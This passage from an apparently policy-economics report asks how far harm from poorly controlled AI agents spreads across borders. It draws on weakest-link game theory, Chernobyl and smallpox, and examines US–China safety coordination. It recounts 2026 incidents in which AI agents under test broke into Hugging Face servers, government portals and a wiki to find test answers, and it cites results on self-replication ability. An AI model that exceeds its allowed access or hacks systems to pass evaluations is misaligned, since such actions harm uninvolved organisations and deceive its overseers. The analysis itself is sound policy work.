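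Several other cases caused less reported damage. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had turned a German wiki into a message board, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Its agents also accessed some data on American government sites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported, and Meta admitted to one such case in August. In October, agents run by the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

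| When (2026) | Builder of the model (all American) | Where the victim was | Worst known effect | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Three organisations, countries unclear | Systems breached | Anthropic, July 30 |
| By June | OpenAI | Germany | Wiki pages taken over | News reports; OpenAI confirmed it on September 5 |
| June | OpenAI | Australia | Unpublished health statistics read | The prime minister, September 24 |
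| July 11–13 | OpenAI | United States | 41 servers compromised | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI took responsibility on July 21 |
| July 25–28 | Anthropic and OpenAI, with AISI running the test | Countries unclear | 19 hostile actions, none successful | AISI, August 4 |
| Disclosed in August | Meta | One organisation, country unclear | System breached | Meta |
| Disclosed in September | OpenAI | United States | Some government website data accessed | OpenAI |
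| October 20 | Reportedly Google, with Trajectory Labs running the agents | United States | Website probed | Both organisations, by November 16 |

The agents' task, more than the location of the builder, seems to have determined who was harmed. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material for their tests. They went to Australian government websites because the evaluation included questions about Australia, as OpenAI explained in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The worst known damage fell in the United States, where all the models were built. That is consistent with harm staying in the builder state, but a simpler explanation is that the agents went where they thought the answers were.

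If that is right, the pattern would differ for a system built elsewhere. A Chinese agent looking for the same test answers might well have attacked the same American company, and the worst damage would then have been outside China. In the only Chinese case described earlier, Alibaba's agent ROME diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, and Alibaba bore most of the cost. One case is not enough to show where harm from Chinese systems usually falls.

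### How long the victims waited

OpenAI sent its first message to the Australian agency that runs the Medicare portal 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not noticed the breach. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, but OpenAI took at least another 29 days to tell Australia. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts better first. He now thinks it is better to warn people sooner, even with partial information.

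The Australian government added to the delay. OpenAI emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on the fifth day, and the prime minister's office heard about it on the ninth. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

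Hugging Face noticed the attack itself and announced the breach on July 16. That was three days before OpenAI, which had built the system, detected suspicious activity on its own side, and four days before OpenAI told Hugging Face who was probably responsible. On the German wiki, moderators were already deleting the agents' pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. Researchers cited by Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that employees had learned of the activity and shut the agents down. OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the episode until September.

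These delays seem to be normal. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such agents, lists 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Some victims will have heard privately sooner, so their median wait was probably shorter. For comparison, a common contract clause gives American defence contractors 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident.

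A country that plans to protect itself by disconnecting from an affected neighbour would need warning within hours, and on this record it could not count on getting it. Companies might report a major disaster faster than a minor breach, but they might also hesitate longer because they would have more to lose. Warning a rival country would be harder still. For example, an American company that told Beijing its agent had been inside a Chinese ministry's computers would be admitting to an intrusion and revealing what its agents can do.

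Slow warning is easier to fix than careless development. OpenAI says it will now notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and it supports mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering. A government could ask a rival to promise immediate notification without sharing any safety methods or paying for anything.

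### Whether larger harm would travel the same way

The incidents show that harm from a badly controlled AI system can reach a country that did not build the system, does not run it and does not know it exists. They are much weaker evidence about a catastrophe, partly because of how the cases came to light. Nearly all of them come from tests of agents that had, or could get, an internet connection, and a failure on an isolated machine would leave no foreign victim. American companies built the models and made many of the disclosures, and a Chinese company with the same problems might not have announced them.

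The damage was also small. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for further incidents. A year at that rate would cost about $180 million, far below the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues stop classing a failure as a deviation. It is even debatable whether the Hugging Face attack was a loss of control. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time if it had understood what they were doing. When a monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity on June 27, the staff on call decided they did not need to halt the test.

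AISI's case shows how much monitoring matters. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, three days after the agents' activity began, and contained the incident within about an hour. The agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to the technical paper quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). OpenAI learned that its model had been involved on August 3, six days after AISI noticed the activity.

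The agents also had limited aims. They were looking for test answers or statistics, and had little reason to keep their access once they found them. An agent that needed lasting access to reach its goal, or that tried to avoid being shut down, would pose a different kind of threat. No publicly known incident in 2026 appears to have involved a model setting up a working copy of itself in another country.

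AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) measures some of the abilities a model would need to replicate itself. It divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy of the model away from its developer, installing it on other machines, and keeping it running there. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the groups, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once when given ten tries at a task. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true in nine groups. The models had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably, and the researchers concluded that none of them posed a credible threat of self-replication.

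By the end of that year, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave success rates above 60% for the two best models on such tests, but said that an attempt outside the laboratory would be unlikely to succeed. The test environments were simplified, and many tasks covered only one step of the process. A model with an independent 60% chance of getting through each of the four parts would get through all of them only about 13% of the time.

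That is less comforting if many agents can try. With ten independent attempts, a 13% chance of success becomes a 75% chance that at least one copy gets established. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Real attempts would not be independent, since a defence that stops one might stop them all. AISI's caveat about real-world conditions was reasonable in 2025, but the models it tested are now old, and new tests would be needed before anyone relied on that caveat for the systems of late 2026.

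### Where the harm from Chernobyl fell

Engineers in other industries also speak of loss of control, and Chernobyl is one of the nuclear examples that Stix and colleagues found. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, in Soviet Ukraine, near the border with Belarus. Other countries learned of it two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Sweden, like Hugging Face, found the evidence before being told what had happened.

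Most of the fallout from Chernobyl landed fairly near the reactor, but a good deal travelled farther. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe had received enough radioactive caesium to count as contaminated. Just over 70% of that area was in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine.

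Illness from the Chernobyl accident was concentrated in a smaller area than the fallout. The UN's radiation committee, UNSCEAR, counts 134 plant staff and emergency workers with acute radiation sickness, 28 of whom died within months. By 2005, doctors in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia had found more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer in people who were children or teenagers at the time of the accident, many of them caused by contaminated milk. Few of these patients died. The World Health Organization has estimated that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people could eventually die from the radiation. In the rest of Europe, average doses were well below what people receive from natural sources in a year.

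Belarus estimated its losses from Chernobyl at $235 billion over 30 years. The burden on Britain was far smaller, though some upland farmers still faced restrictions on selling their sheep in 2012.

How much of Chernobyl's damage counts as harm to the state that built the reactor depends on the date. In 1986 the three worst-hit countries were part of the Soviet Union, so the builder bore most of the damage. When the Soviet Union broke up five years later, the contaminated fields in Belarus became the result of an accident in a foreign country. Small neighbours are in the most awkward position in such accidents, because they can suffer as badly as the builder but have no say in how careful it is.

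The figures also give a rough idea of how much foreigners would pay to prevent such an accident. In the earlier example, a safety measure costs 10 and cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point. If the accident would cost the world 2,000, and the losses are split like the contaminated land, with 70% at home and 30% abroad, the measure is worth 14 to the builder and 6 to all other countries combined. The builder should therefore pay for it even without help, but the other countries together gain too little to justify paying the full 10.

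The Soviet Union bore most of the harm from the Chernobyl accident, yet it had run the reactor carelessly. A government may therefore fail to prevent an accident even when its own country would suffer most. Western governments later paid to make other Soviet-designed reactors safer, even though most of the benefit would go to people living near them.

Chernobyl is a poor model for how harm from an AI system spreads, because fallout thins out as it travels, while every copy of a program works as well as the first, even on another continent. Portugal's distance from Chernobyl protected it from the fallout, but would not protect it from an AI system copied to a server in Lisbon.

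### Which failures would stay local

Failures as small as those of 2026 will probably keep crossing borders, since they need little more than an internet connection to do so. They harm each victim too little to justify paying for a rival's safety work. At the other extreme, strict loss of control affects everyone by definition. Bounded failures between these extremes are the difficult cases, and how far their damage spreads depends on what carries it.

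| Failure | Where most of the harm would probably fall | Would it end if the developer turned off its machines? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a website or data portal | A few organisations in any country | Yes, apart from repairs |
| A system locks people out of infrastructure it helps to run | The builder state and foreign customers | Partly, because recovery could take months |
| A system tampers with widely used software | Every country that uses the software | No |
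| Copies of a system run in several countries | Wherever the copies can find targets | No |
| A system sets off a financial panic or military crisis | Trading partners, or the states in the conflict | No |
| A system helps to release an engineered pathogen | Nearly every country | No |

Most of this table is judgement, since nothing in its last five rows has happened on a large scale. The second row most strongly supports the view that the state that builds the system suffers most, while the last four most strongly support the view that careless developers anywhere endanger everyone.

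In a future incident, the most useful observation would be whether the harm abroad stops after the developer turns its machines off. If it does, foreign governments mainly need quick warning and a developer willing to shut them down. If the harm continues, those governments depend on how careful the developer was beforehand, and the case for raising its standards becomes much stronger.

Evaluators could start studying how far harm spreads before an accident happens. They already test agents in simulated networks, as OpenAI describes in its account of the AISI incident. They could build a sealed simulation of several countries' networks, release an agent in one of them, cut off the computers it started from, and measure how much harm continues in the others. Such a test would provide little evidence about pandemics or military crises, but it could show whether software failures tend to leave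 no lasting access, as in the Medicare portal break-in, or continue after their source is cut off.

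## Whether rival states raise the lowest level of safety on their own

A country that would suffer from a careless developer abroad has an interest in making that developer more careful. But it need not pay for this if the developer's own government will raise standards once it expects other governments to do the same. Economists have worked out when self-interested parties raise standards this way under the weakest-link rule, and tested their answer in experiments with people playing for money. The answer is more hopeful than for most public goods, unless the parties are also rivals.

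### A problem of trust

A textbook by Jack and David Hirshleifer reduces the weakest-link rule to a two-player game, which Brooks reproduces. A player who contributes gives up 1. If both contribute, each gets a benefit of 2; otherwise, neither gets any benefit. If the players are states A and B, and contributing means taking care over AI, the payoffs are as follows (A's first).

| | B is careful | B skimps |
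|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| A skimps | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A does best by doing whatever it expects B to do. If B is careful, being careful gets A 1 instead of 0, and if B skimps, skimping gets A 0 instead of −1. The same is true for B, so mutual care and mutual skimping are both stable, meaning neither state gains by changing course alone.

Both states prefer mutual care, and each only needs enough confidence that the other will be careful. Free riding is not a problem, because a state that skimps on safety gains nothing from its rival's care. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 2p − 1 to A on average, so A should be careful if p is above one half. The Hirshleifers thought that players would sensibly settle on contributing.

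Each party needs more confidence in the others when the group is larger, because one party that skimps on safety is enough to waste everyone else's effort. If the payoffs stay the same and the others decide independently, a party in a group of three does better by being careful only if it is at least about 71% sure that each of the others will be careful too. In a group of ten, it needs to be about 93% sure of each.

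States choose how careful to be, and Varian shows that when effort comes in degrees, the parties can settle at any common level from zero up to the level wanted by the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Suppose each unit of effort costs a state 1, and when protection is at x, a little more is worth v × (1 − x/10) per unit. State A has a v of 5 and would stop at 8. State B, which cares less, has a v of 2 and would stop at 5. Every common level from 0 to 5 is stable. At 3, for example, neither state gains by doing more alone, since the extra would be wasted, and neither gains by doing less.

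The two states can therefore end up with too little safety for two reasons. They may get stuck below 5 because neither trusts the other to go higher. Even if they reach 5, that is less than the level of about 7.1 they would choose if they pooled their costs and benefits.

Acting in turn removes the first of these problems. If A moves first and B can see what A has done, Varian finds that the only outcome is the best of the stable ones, which is 5 in this example. A goes to 5 because it knows that B will match any level up to 5 but nothing higher. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the prediction that free riding would be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. The results strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules when people chose in turn. When they chose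 at the same time, they got only part of the way to the predicted outcome. Even when people act in turn, laboratory groups have often stayed at low effort after a leader set a good example.

To go first, a government has to take precautions that its rival can see. The rival can see new laws and published test results, but it mostly can't see how closely a company watches its own AI agents.

The hopeful part of this theory also depends on the strict weakest-link rule, which probably does not describe AI well. If the risks from different developers are small and independent, they roughly add up, and each state gains about as much from its own care whatever its rival does, so trust matters much less. But each state stops adding care when the benefit to itself no longer justifies the cost, and it benefits from its rival's care for free. In Varian's model of the summation rule, normally only the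 party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes any effort.

### When a state can protect itself

Brooks pointed out that a citizen of Hirshleifer's island who doubts his neighbour can wall off his own plot for 1.5 times the cost of guarding only his coast. In the two-player game, he would pay 1.5 for a benefit of 2, a net gain of 0.5 whatever the neighbour does.

With this choice, no citizen would leave himself unprotected for a payoff of 0, because he could wall himself off and get 0.5. A citizen who walls himself off still guards his own part of the coast, so his neighbour can complete the ring around the island at the ordinary cost of 1. Guarding his own coast is therefore worthwhile for each citizen, whether his neighbour does the same or builds the extra wall. Each citizen can work this out, so the trust problem disappears.

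This does not work for AI, because a government that hardens its hospitals and power grid against escaped systems does not make its own developers more careful, so its rival gains nothing. If such a defence also costs 1.5, each state can be sure of 0.5. It should then rely on its rival's care only if 2p − 1 is more than 0.5, so it must be more than 75% sure that its rival will be careful, rather than more than 50%. An affordable defence rules out the worst outcome but makes mutual care harder to reach.

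Brooks also doubts that an agreement always improves on separate action. A collective dike has the same height for everyone. If one citizen wants a high dike and the other would pay for almost none, the first may do better behind his own wall than behind a shared one built to suit them both. His example from outside economics is the Atlantic convoys of the Second World War, which in theory moved at the speed of the slowest ship. In practice they left ships with engine trouble behind, and the *Queen Mary* sailed most of the way alone because it was too fast for the submarines. A state with very good defences might likewise prefer relying on them to joining a treaty weakened by its least willing member, though no state is known to have defences that good against AI.

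### Students in large groups and in pairs

The best-known test of the weakest-link game is by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990). Each student in a group of 14 to 16 Texas A&M University undergraduates chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to the others. Crawford (1991) describes the payments in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. In each round, a student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

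As in the Hirshleifers' game, the benefit of a unit is twice its cost, so a student deciding between 7 and 1 needs at least even odds that everyone else has chosen 7. In a group of 15, that takes about 95% confidence in each of the other 14. The students did not have that much confidence, and their first choices were widely scattered. Effort then fell quickly, and by the tenth round 72% were choosing the lowest level.

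The experimenters then made effort free. In the first round 84% of the students chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did, so they understood the game. When the experimenters brought the cost back, effort collapsed again, and within five rounds 84% chose the lowest level. Their earlier success had not taught them to trust one another, which is a reason to doubt that a temporary subsidy for safety would leave good habits behind.

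Pairs did much better, provided the partners stayed together. With the same payments, 90% of the students in fixed pairs reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters gave the students a new partner in every round, their choices showed no clear trend. Having only one other person to trust was not enough, and the students also seem to have needed to expect more rounds with that person. *When and Why?*, a survey of this research (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), reports a similar result from a simpler game by Clark and Sefton. In the first round, 60% of people in lasting pairs took the risk of cooperating, compared with 30% of people who would soon have a new partner.

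Devetag and Ortmann found that other researchers had reproduced the collapse many times, in groups as small as six. Yet they conclude that such failures are probably the exception, inside and outside the laboratory, because so many things prevent them. People do better when they can say beforehand what they intend to do, when effort costs less, and when a small group can see everyone's choices after each round. In one experiment, Weber started with small groups that had learned to cooperate and added members slowly, showing each newcomer the group's record. Groups that grew this way could keep their effort high.

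The United States and China look more like a fixed pair than a large group. They are the two leading AI powers, they will deal with each other for decades, and they can talk. This is the most encouraging reading of these results for anyone who hopes states will raise the lowest safety standard on their own.

AI developers look more like the large group in the experiment. The Future of Life Institute's index alone covers nine companies, and a company that doubts any of the others has a reason to hold back on safety. Governments can help because each can impose a minimum level of safety on its own companies, whereas no student in the experiment could impose one on another. An agreement between two states could then replace one among a dozen companies. It would work only if each government could bring its least safe developer up to the agreed level, and it would leave out developers in third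 countries, such as Mistral in France.

Coordination was also easier in the laboratory than it would be among rival states in some ways. The students learned the group's lowest effort after every round, whereas no government knows how careful the least careful foreign developer is. The students could recover from a bad round, but states could not recover from a permanent loss of control. And no student gained anything by being less careful than the rest, whereas a state might.

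### When skimping brings an advantage

When two states compete over AI, either may gain by being less careful than the other. If state B spends months testing a system and state A does not, A may reach a new market or a military capability first. This advantage, with value g, goes to a state that skimps on safety while its rival is careful.

| | B is careful | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 1, 1 | −1, g |
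| A skimps | g, −1 | 0, 0 |

As long as g is below 1, mutual care remains stable but requires more trust. Being careful still yields 2p − 1 on average, and skimping now yields g × p, so A should be careful only if p is above 1/(2 − g). That threshold is 50% when g is 0, 67% when g is 0.5, and 83% when g is 0.8. Once g exceeds 1, each state does better by skimping, however much it trusts the other, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 1. The trust problem has become a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of individually sensible choices that leave both parties worse off.

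The threshold is 1 only because care lowers a state's payoff by 1 and the protection raises it by 2. If the protection raised it by 10, mutual care would remain stable until g reached 9. So the more a government fears losing control of AI, the larger the advantage from haste it can resist. Persuading a rival that the danger is real could do as much good as reducing that advantage.

Even a small g makes promises less believable. In the original game, a state that means to skimp gets 0 whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to lie about its plans. With any g above zero, it wants its rival to be careful, so it will promise to be careful even if it means to skimp. The game theorist Robert Aumann suggested that talk would lose its value in such situations, and Devetag and Ortmann cite two experiments that support him.

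*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, makes a similar argument in words about companies. It lists five things that help competitors cooperate on safety: trust, a large shared gain if everyone cooperates, a large shared loss if nobody does, a limited gain from not cooperating when the other side does (a small g), and a limited loss from cooperating alone (corresponding to the −1 in the table).

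It is less certain that g is large in AI than talk of a race suggests. Askell and colleagues point out that being second often has advantages, because a follower can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They choose to analyse the more pessimistic case, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount. They also note that the race may have no end, in which case its leaders would compete to stay ahead indefinitely.

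The strongest temptation may also come from competitors at home. Thorbecke (2026) observes in a Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, that the strongest pressure on Silicon Valley's leaders seems to come from one another, though they often say China leaves them no choice but to race. If she is right, each government could remove much of the temptation by holding all its companies to the same rule, without asking anything of the other government.

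### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), replaces the single number g with a fuller model of a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's system is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival whose system is safe. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind at all, to 1, where it minds as much as it would a disaster.

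In an example with two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2. At full enmity, the follower would accept any chance of winning safely, however small. It can overtake unless the leader's safety level is 0.2 or less, so the leader chooses 0.2 and there is an 80% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5. The follower could overtake only by dropping to less than 0.3, which would give it at most a 30% chance of winning safely. Letting the leader win is worth at least as much to the follower, because it gives a 50% chance of a safe win by the leader, which the follower values at 0.6 times a safe win of its own. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

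This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a lead allows more safety, but it suggests that reducing hostility does too. Halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues also find that adding teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that letting teams know one another's capabilities can as well. When two teams know they are nearly level, the leader can take few precautions without risking its lead. Teams that are unsure of their position have less reason to reduce safety so far.

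The model is deliberately simple, with one race, one winner and no laws or treaties, and it treats all the harm as shared. It also focuses mainly on the leading team. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can give up safety for better performance, and gives more reason to worry about the trailing state, which may gamble on unsafe technology if its rival is a bitter one. On that view, a long American lead might make American developers more careful and Chinese ones less so, which would be a net loss under the weakest-link rule because everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer.

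### What an agreement could add

An agreement adds little if states are alike and do not gain from skimping on safety. Varian shows that identical parties who trust each other settle at the level that is best for them jointly, so a treaty only has to help them find it. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, likewise find that identical countries do not need a treaty to coordinate their policies.

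Unequal countries can gain from a treaty, but Caparrós and Finus find that it fails unless some of them pay others. In the earlier example, moving from 5 to the joint optimum of 7.1 would benefit A, which values protection highly, by about 2.1, while B would lose about 0.5. B will refuse to sign unless A covers its loss, which A could easily do. With payments, some kinds of inequality can make an agreement more stable, but these tend to be the kinds that leave little to gain from cooperating. A minimum standard without payments will probably stay close to what the least willing state would have done anyway.

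A state may also not know how costly the other finds safety. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011), a preliminary paper, begins with two countries trying to keep weapons from a common enemy, who will look for the less guarded source. Each country knows only its own costs. It holds back because its effort would be wasted if the other country had high costs and guarded its weapons less. Even the best stable outcome then gives both countries less protection than they could have.

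Talking can solve this if the countries share enough detail. In the model, if they can reveal their exact costs, honesty is a stable outcome and leaves them as well off as if they had known everything from the start. If they can say only whether their situation is broadly favourable, they cannot both be honest. The model leaves out rivalry, which would give them a further reason to mislead. For AI, a government's general assurance that it takes safety seriously would be much less useful than a figure for how much money and time a particular test takes its developers.

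When g is above 1, an agreement also has to make states lose more than they gain by skimping. If g is 1.5 and inspectors catch half of all skimping, the penalty has to be more than 1 to make care worthwhile again. If they catch only a tenth, it has to be more than 5.

Varian considers how a court might set penalties when a computer system fails. Making one party pay for all the damage does not work in general under the weakest-link rule, because everyone's care is needed and a party that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. It works better to set a level of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it. With a known standard, the parties also know which of the many stable levels of care to aim for. No court could make the United States or China pay damages, but a treaty could set a similar standard and attach a lesser penalty, such as loss of market access. The penalty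 would have to apply as soon as a state fell below the standard, because a bad enough disaster would leave nobody to enforce it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By early September 2026, the American and Chinese governments had said they would resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year gap. Thorbecke advised them not to seek a sweeping deal. She thought the talks would succeed if each side could see what the other feared and how it was responding, so that neither used suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. She also wanted the talks kept separate from tariffs and chips, so that neither side could trade a promise about catastrophic risks for a concession on something else.

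After President Trump met President Xi later that month, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on September 25, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

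As reported, neither part of this arrangement sets a minimum level of safety or allows one country to check the other's developers. The incident channel deals with failures that have already happened, but it could shorten the long waits victims had in 2026 if governments hear of incidents from their own companies in time to use it. The dialogue does not directly reduce the advantage from skimping on safety, but it might raise each side's confidence in the other, which could be enough if that advantage is small.

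Chinese officials are also suspicious of safety talks. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. In July, Xi said that AI must always stay under human control, but he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". A Chinese negotiator may therefore think that a proposed minimum standard is meant to slow China down and that the United States might not follow it. The standard would be easier to accept if it took effect for both countries' companies on the same date.

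There are signs that China is becoming more careful without any agreement. Thorbecke cites a report by Concordia AI, which found that Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems in April 2026 than in June 2025. Regulators' concerns have also widened from what AI systems say to what they do. This fits the idea that states act on dangers they have come to believe in. But publishing more research doesn't mean taking more precautions, and the companies lag behind. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results alongside any release over the past year.

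Given that last figure, the two governments could soon adopt a minimum standard by each requiring its developers to publish safety test results with every major release. Compliance would be easy to check, because anyone abroad can see whether a company has published. The results would show how a system behaves when people try to misuse it or leave it unsupervised. The governments would have to choose carefully what developers publish, since Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that detailed news of a rival's capabilities could speed up the race. A company could still run easy tests and publish flattering numbers. Preventing this would require inspectors or a shared set of tests, and neither government is reported to have offered either to the other.

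## Whether helping a rival with safety lowers the risk

A government that cannot persuade a rival to raise its standards can still offer to help. In 1990, the economist Simon Vicary made a selfish case for such offers, arguing that under the weakest-link rule a donor may pay for another country's effort because that country's effort limits the donor's own protection. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, quote his remark that such gifts can "involve no altruism on the part of donors". The argument works best when the receiver wants more safety but cannot afford it.

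### When a gift pays for itself

Lei and colleagues model two countries with the same preferences but different wealth. Each divides its wealth between its own consumption and a shared good, and the smaller contribution sets how much of the good both get. In the version they tested, each country would like to spend two-thirds of its wealth on the shared good.

Suppose the two countries have a combined wealth of 10, of which the poor one has 1.75. The poor country contributes about 1.17, and the rich country matches that, because anything more would be wasted. If the rich country first gives 2.25 to the poor one, the poor country has 4 and contributes about 2.67, which the rich country again matches. The rich country ends up 35% better off by the model's measure of welfare, even though it gave away more than a quarter of its wealth.

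With these preferences, the rich country gains from giving only if the poor country has less than 40% of their combined wealth.

Lei and colleagues tested the model on 140 students in New Zealand, who played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. In some pairs the partners had 6.25 and 3.75 to spend, and in others 8.25 and 1.75. Either partner could give the other money to spend freely, or in-kind help that was added directly to the receiver's contribution. The table compares the average results of the last 20 rounds with the results players would get if they coordinated perfectly.

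| | Small gap in wealth | Large gap in wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the shared good with no gifts, in theory | 2 | 1 |
| Level with the best gift, in theory | 3 | 3 |
| Actual level when donors could give money | 2.42 | 2.46 |
| Actual level when donors could give help in kind | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| Richer partner's payoff with no gifts, in theory | 25 | 19 |
| Richer partner's actual payoff, money | 23.5 | 23.8 |
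| Richer partner's actual payoff, help in kind | 22.1 | 25.7 |

Richer partners did much better than they could have done without giving when the gap was large, but when it was small they ended up with less than if they had matched what the poorer partner could afford. The experiment had no group of students who were unable to give, and such students might have fallen short of 25 too. The financial gap between the United States and China is closer to the small one. China can afford to make its AI systems safer, so a cash gift from Washington would be hard to justify on these grounds. The case for sharing a method is better because the donor keeps the method.

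It also mattered whether the gift was money or help in kind. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) showed that money can leave both countries better off than help in kind if they are equally good at producing the shared good. In the experiment, this held only when the gap was small. When the gap was large, help in kind did better, largely because poor partners spent too much of the money on themselves. *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (Jayaraman and Kanbur, 1999) adds that a selfish donor's best mix of gifts and its own contributions usually depends on the aggregation rule.

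Arce and Sandler do not model gifts, but one of their examples shows how subsidizing safety in one country could lead both countries to contribute more under the weaker-link rule. Two countries can each contribute up to two units, and each unit costs 2. In the stable outcomes, one country contributes one unit and the other nothing. If the cost falls to 1 in one country, a new stable outcome appears in which that country contributes two units and the other one.

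If the second country pays for that cost reduction, its net payoff in the new outcome is 2.5. Its payoff was previously 1 if it was the only contributor and 3 if it was the free rider, so the subsidy makes it better off only if it was already contributing.

### A receiver that does not want to be safer

The experiment could not show what happens when the receiver cares less about the shared good than the donor does, because all the students had the same taste for it, but the model can. Suppose a country has a wealth of 10 and wants to spend only 20% of it, or 2, on safety. A gift of 1 in money raises its safety spending to 2.2. A gift of 1 in kind has the same effect, because the country needs to add only 1.2 of its own money to reach that level and spends the rest elsewhere. Further help in kind adds its full value to safety only once the gift exceeds 2.5, when the receiver has stopped contributing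 and the donor is paying for everything.

A foreign donor can take over a vaccination campaign, at least for a while, but a foreign AI company's own managers decide whether to run a test or delay a release. Help for a developer that is indifferent to safety will therefore mostly free up money for its other plans.

A payment that depends on results can work better than a gift. In the earlier example of a safety measure that cost 10, the rival could pay its 6 only once the measure was in place, but it would need a way to check that it was.

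### Smallpox

The campaign against smallpox is good evidence that this kind of help can work. As long as the virus circulated anywhere, countries that had got rid of it still had to guard against its return, so the last infected country determined when everyone could stop. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) explains that some infected countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease. Success depended on help from others.

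The Center for Global Development, a US think tank, puts the cost of the smallpox eradication campaign at $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979. International donors gave $98 million in total, and countries where the disease was still spreading paid $200 million. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* reports that the United States was the largest donor and that every 26 days it now saves as much as it gave, because it no longer has to vaccinate people or treat the disease.

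Raising the money was still difficult. Barrett estimates that the worldwide benefits were more than 400 times the cost, and theory suggests that free riding should not have been a problem, but he concludes that success was far from inevitable. If governments hesitated to fund a programme that had such a high return and threatened nobody, they will hesitate more to help a rival's AI companies.

The infected countries also wanted to be rid of smallpox, and they paid two-thirds of the bill. Such willingness is not guaranteed, even for a disease. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* cites an earlier paper in which Barrett pointed out that the last country to eliminate a disease ends it for the whole world but considers only its own benefit. A developer deciding how much safety testing to do is in a similar position.

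Giving away smallpox vaccine was also unusually safe. No government could use spare doses to gain an advantage over the donors, and vaccination did not lead people to spread smallpox in other ways. The Cold War rivals also did not have to help each other, because the Soviet Union, which had proposed the campaign in 1958, and the United States both supported work in poorer countries. Both wanted to eradicate smallpox, and neither had to wonder whether the campaign was making the other stronger.

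### Old reactors

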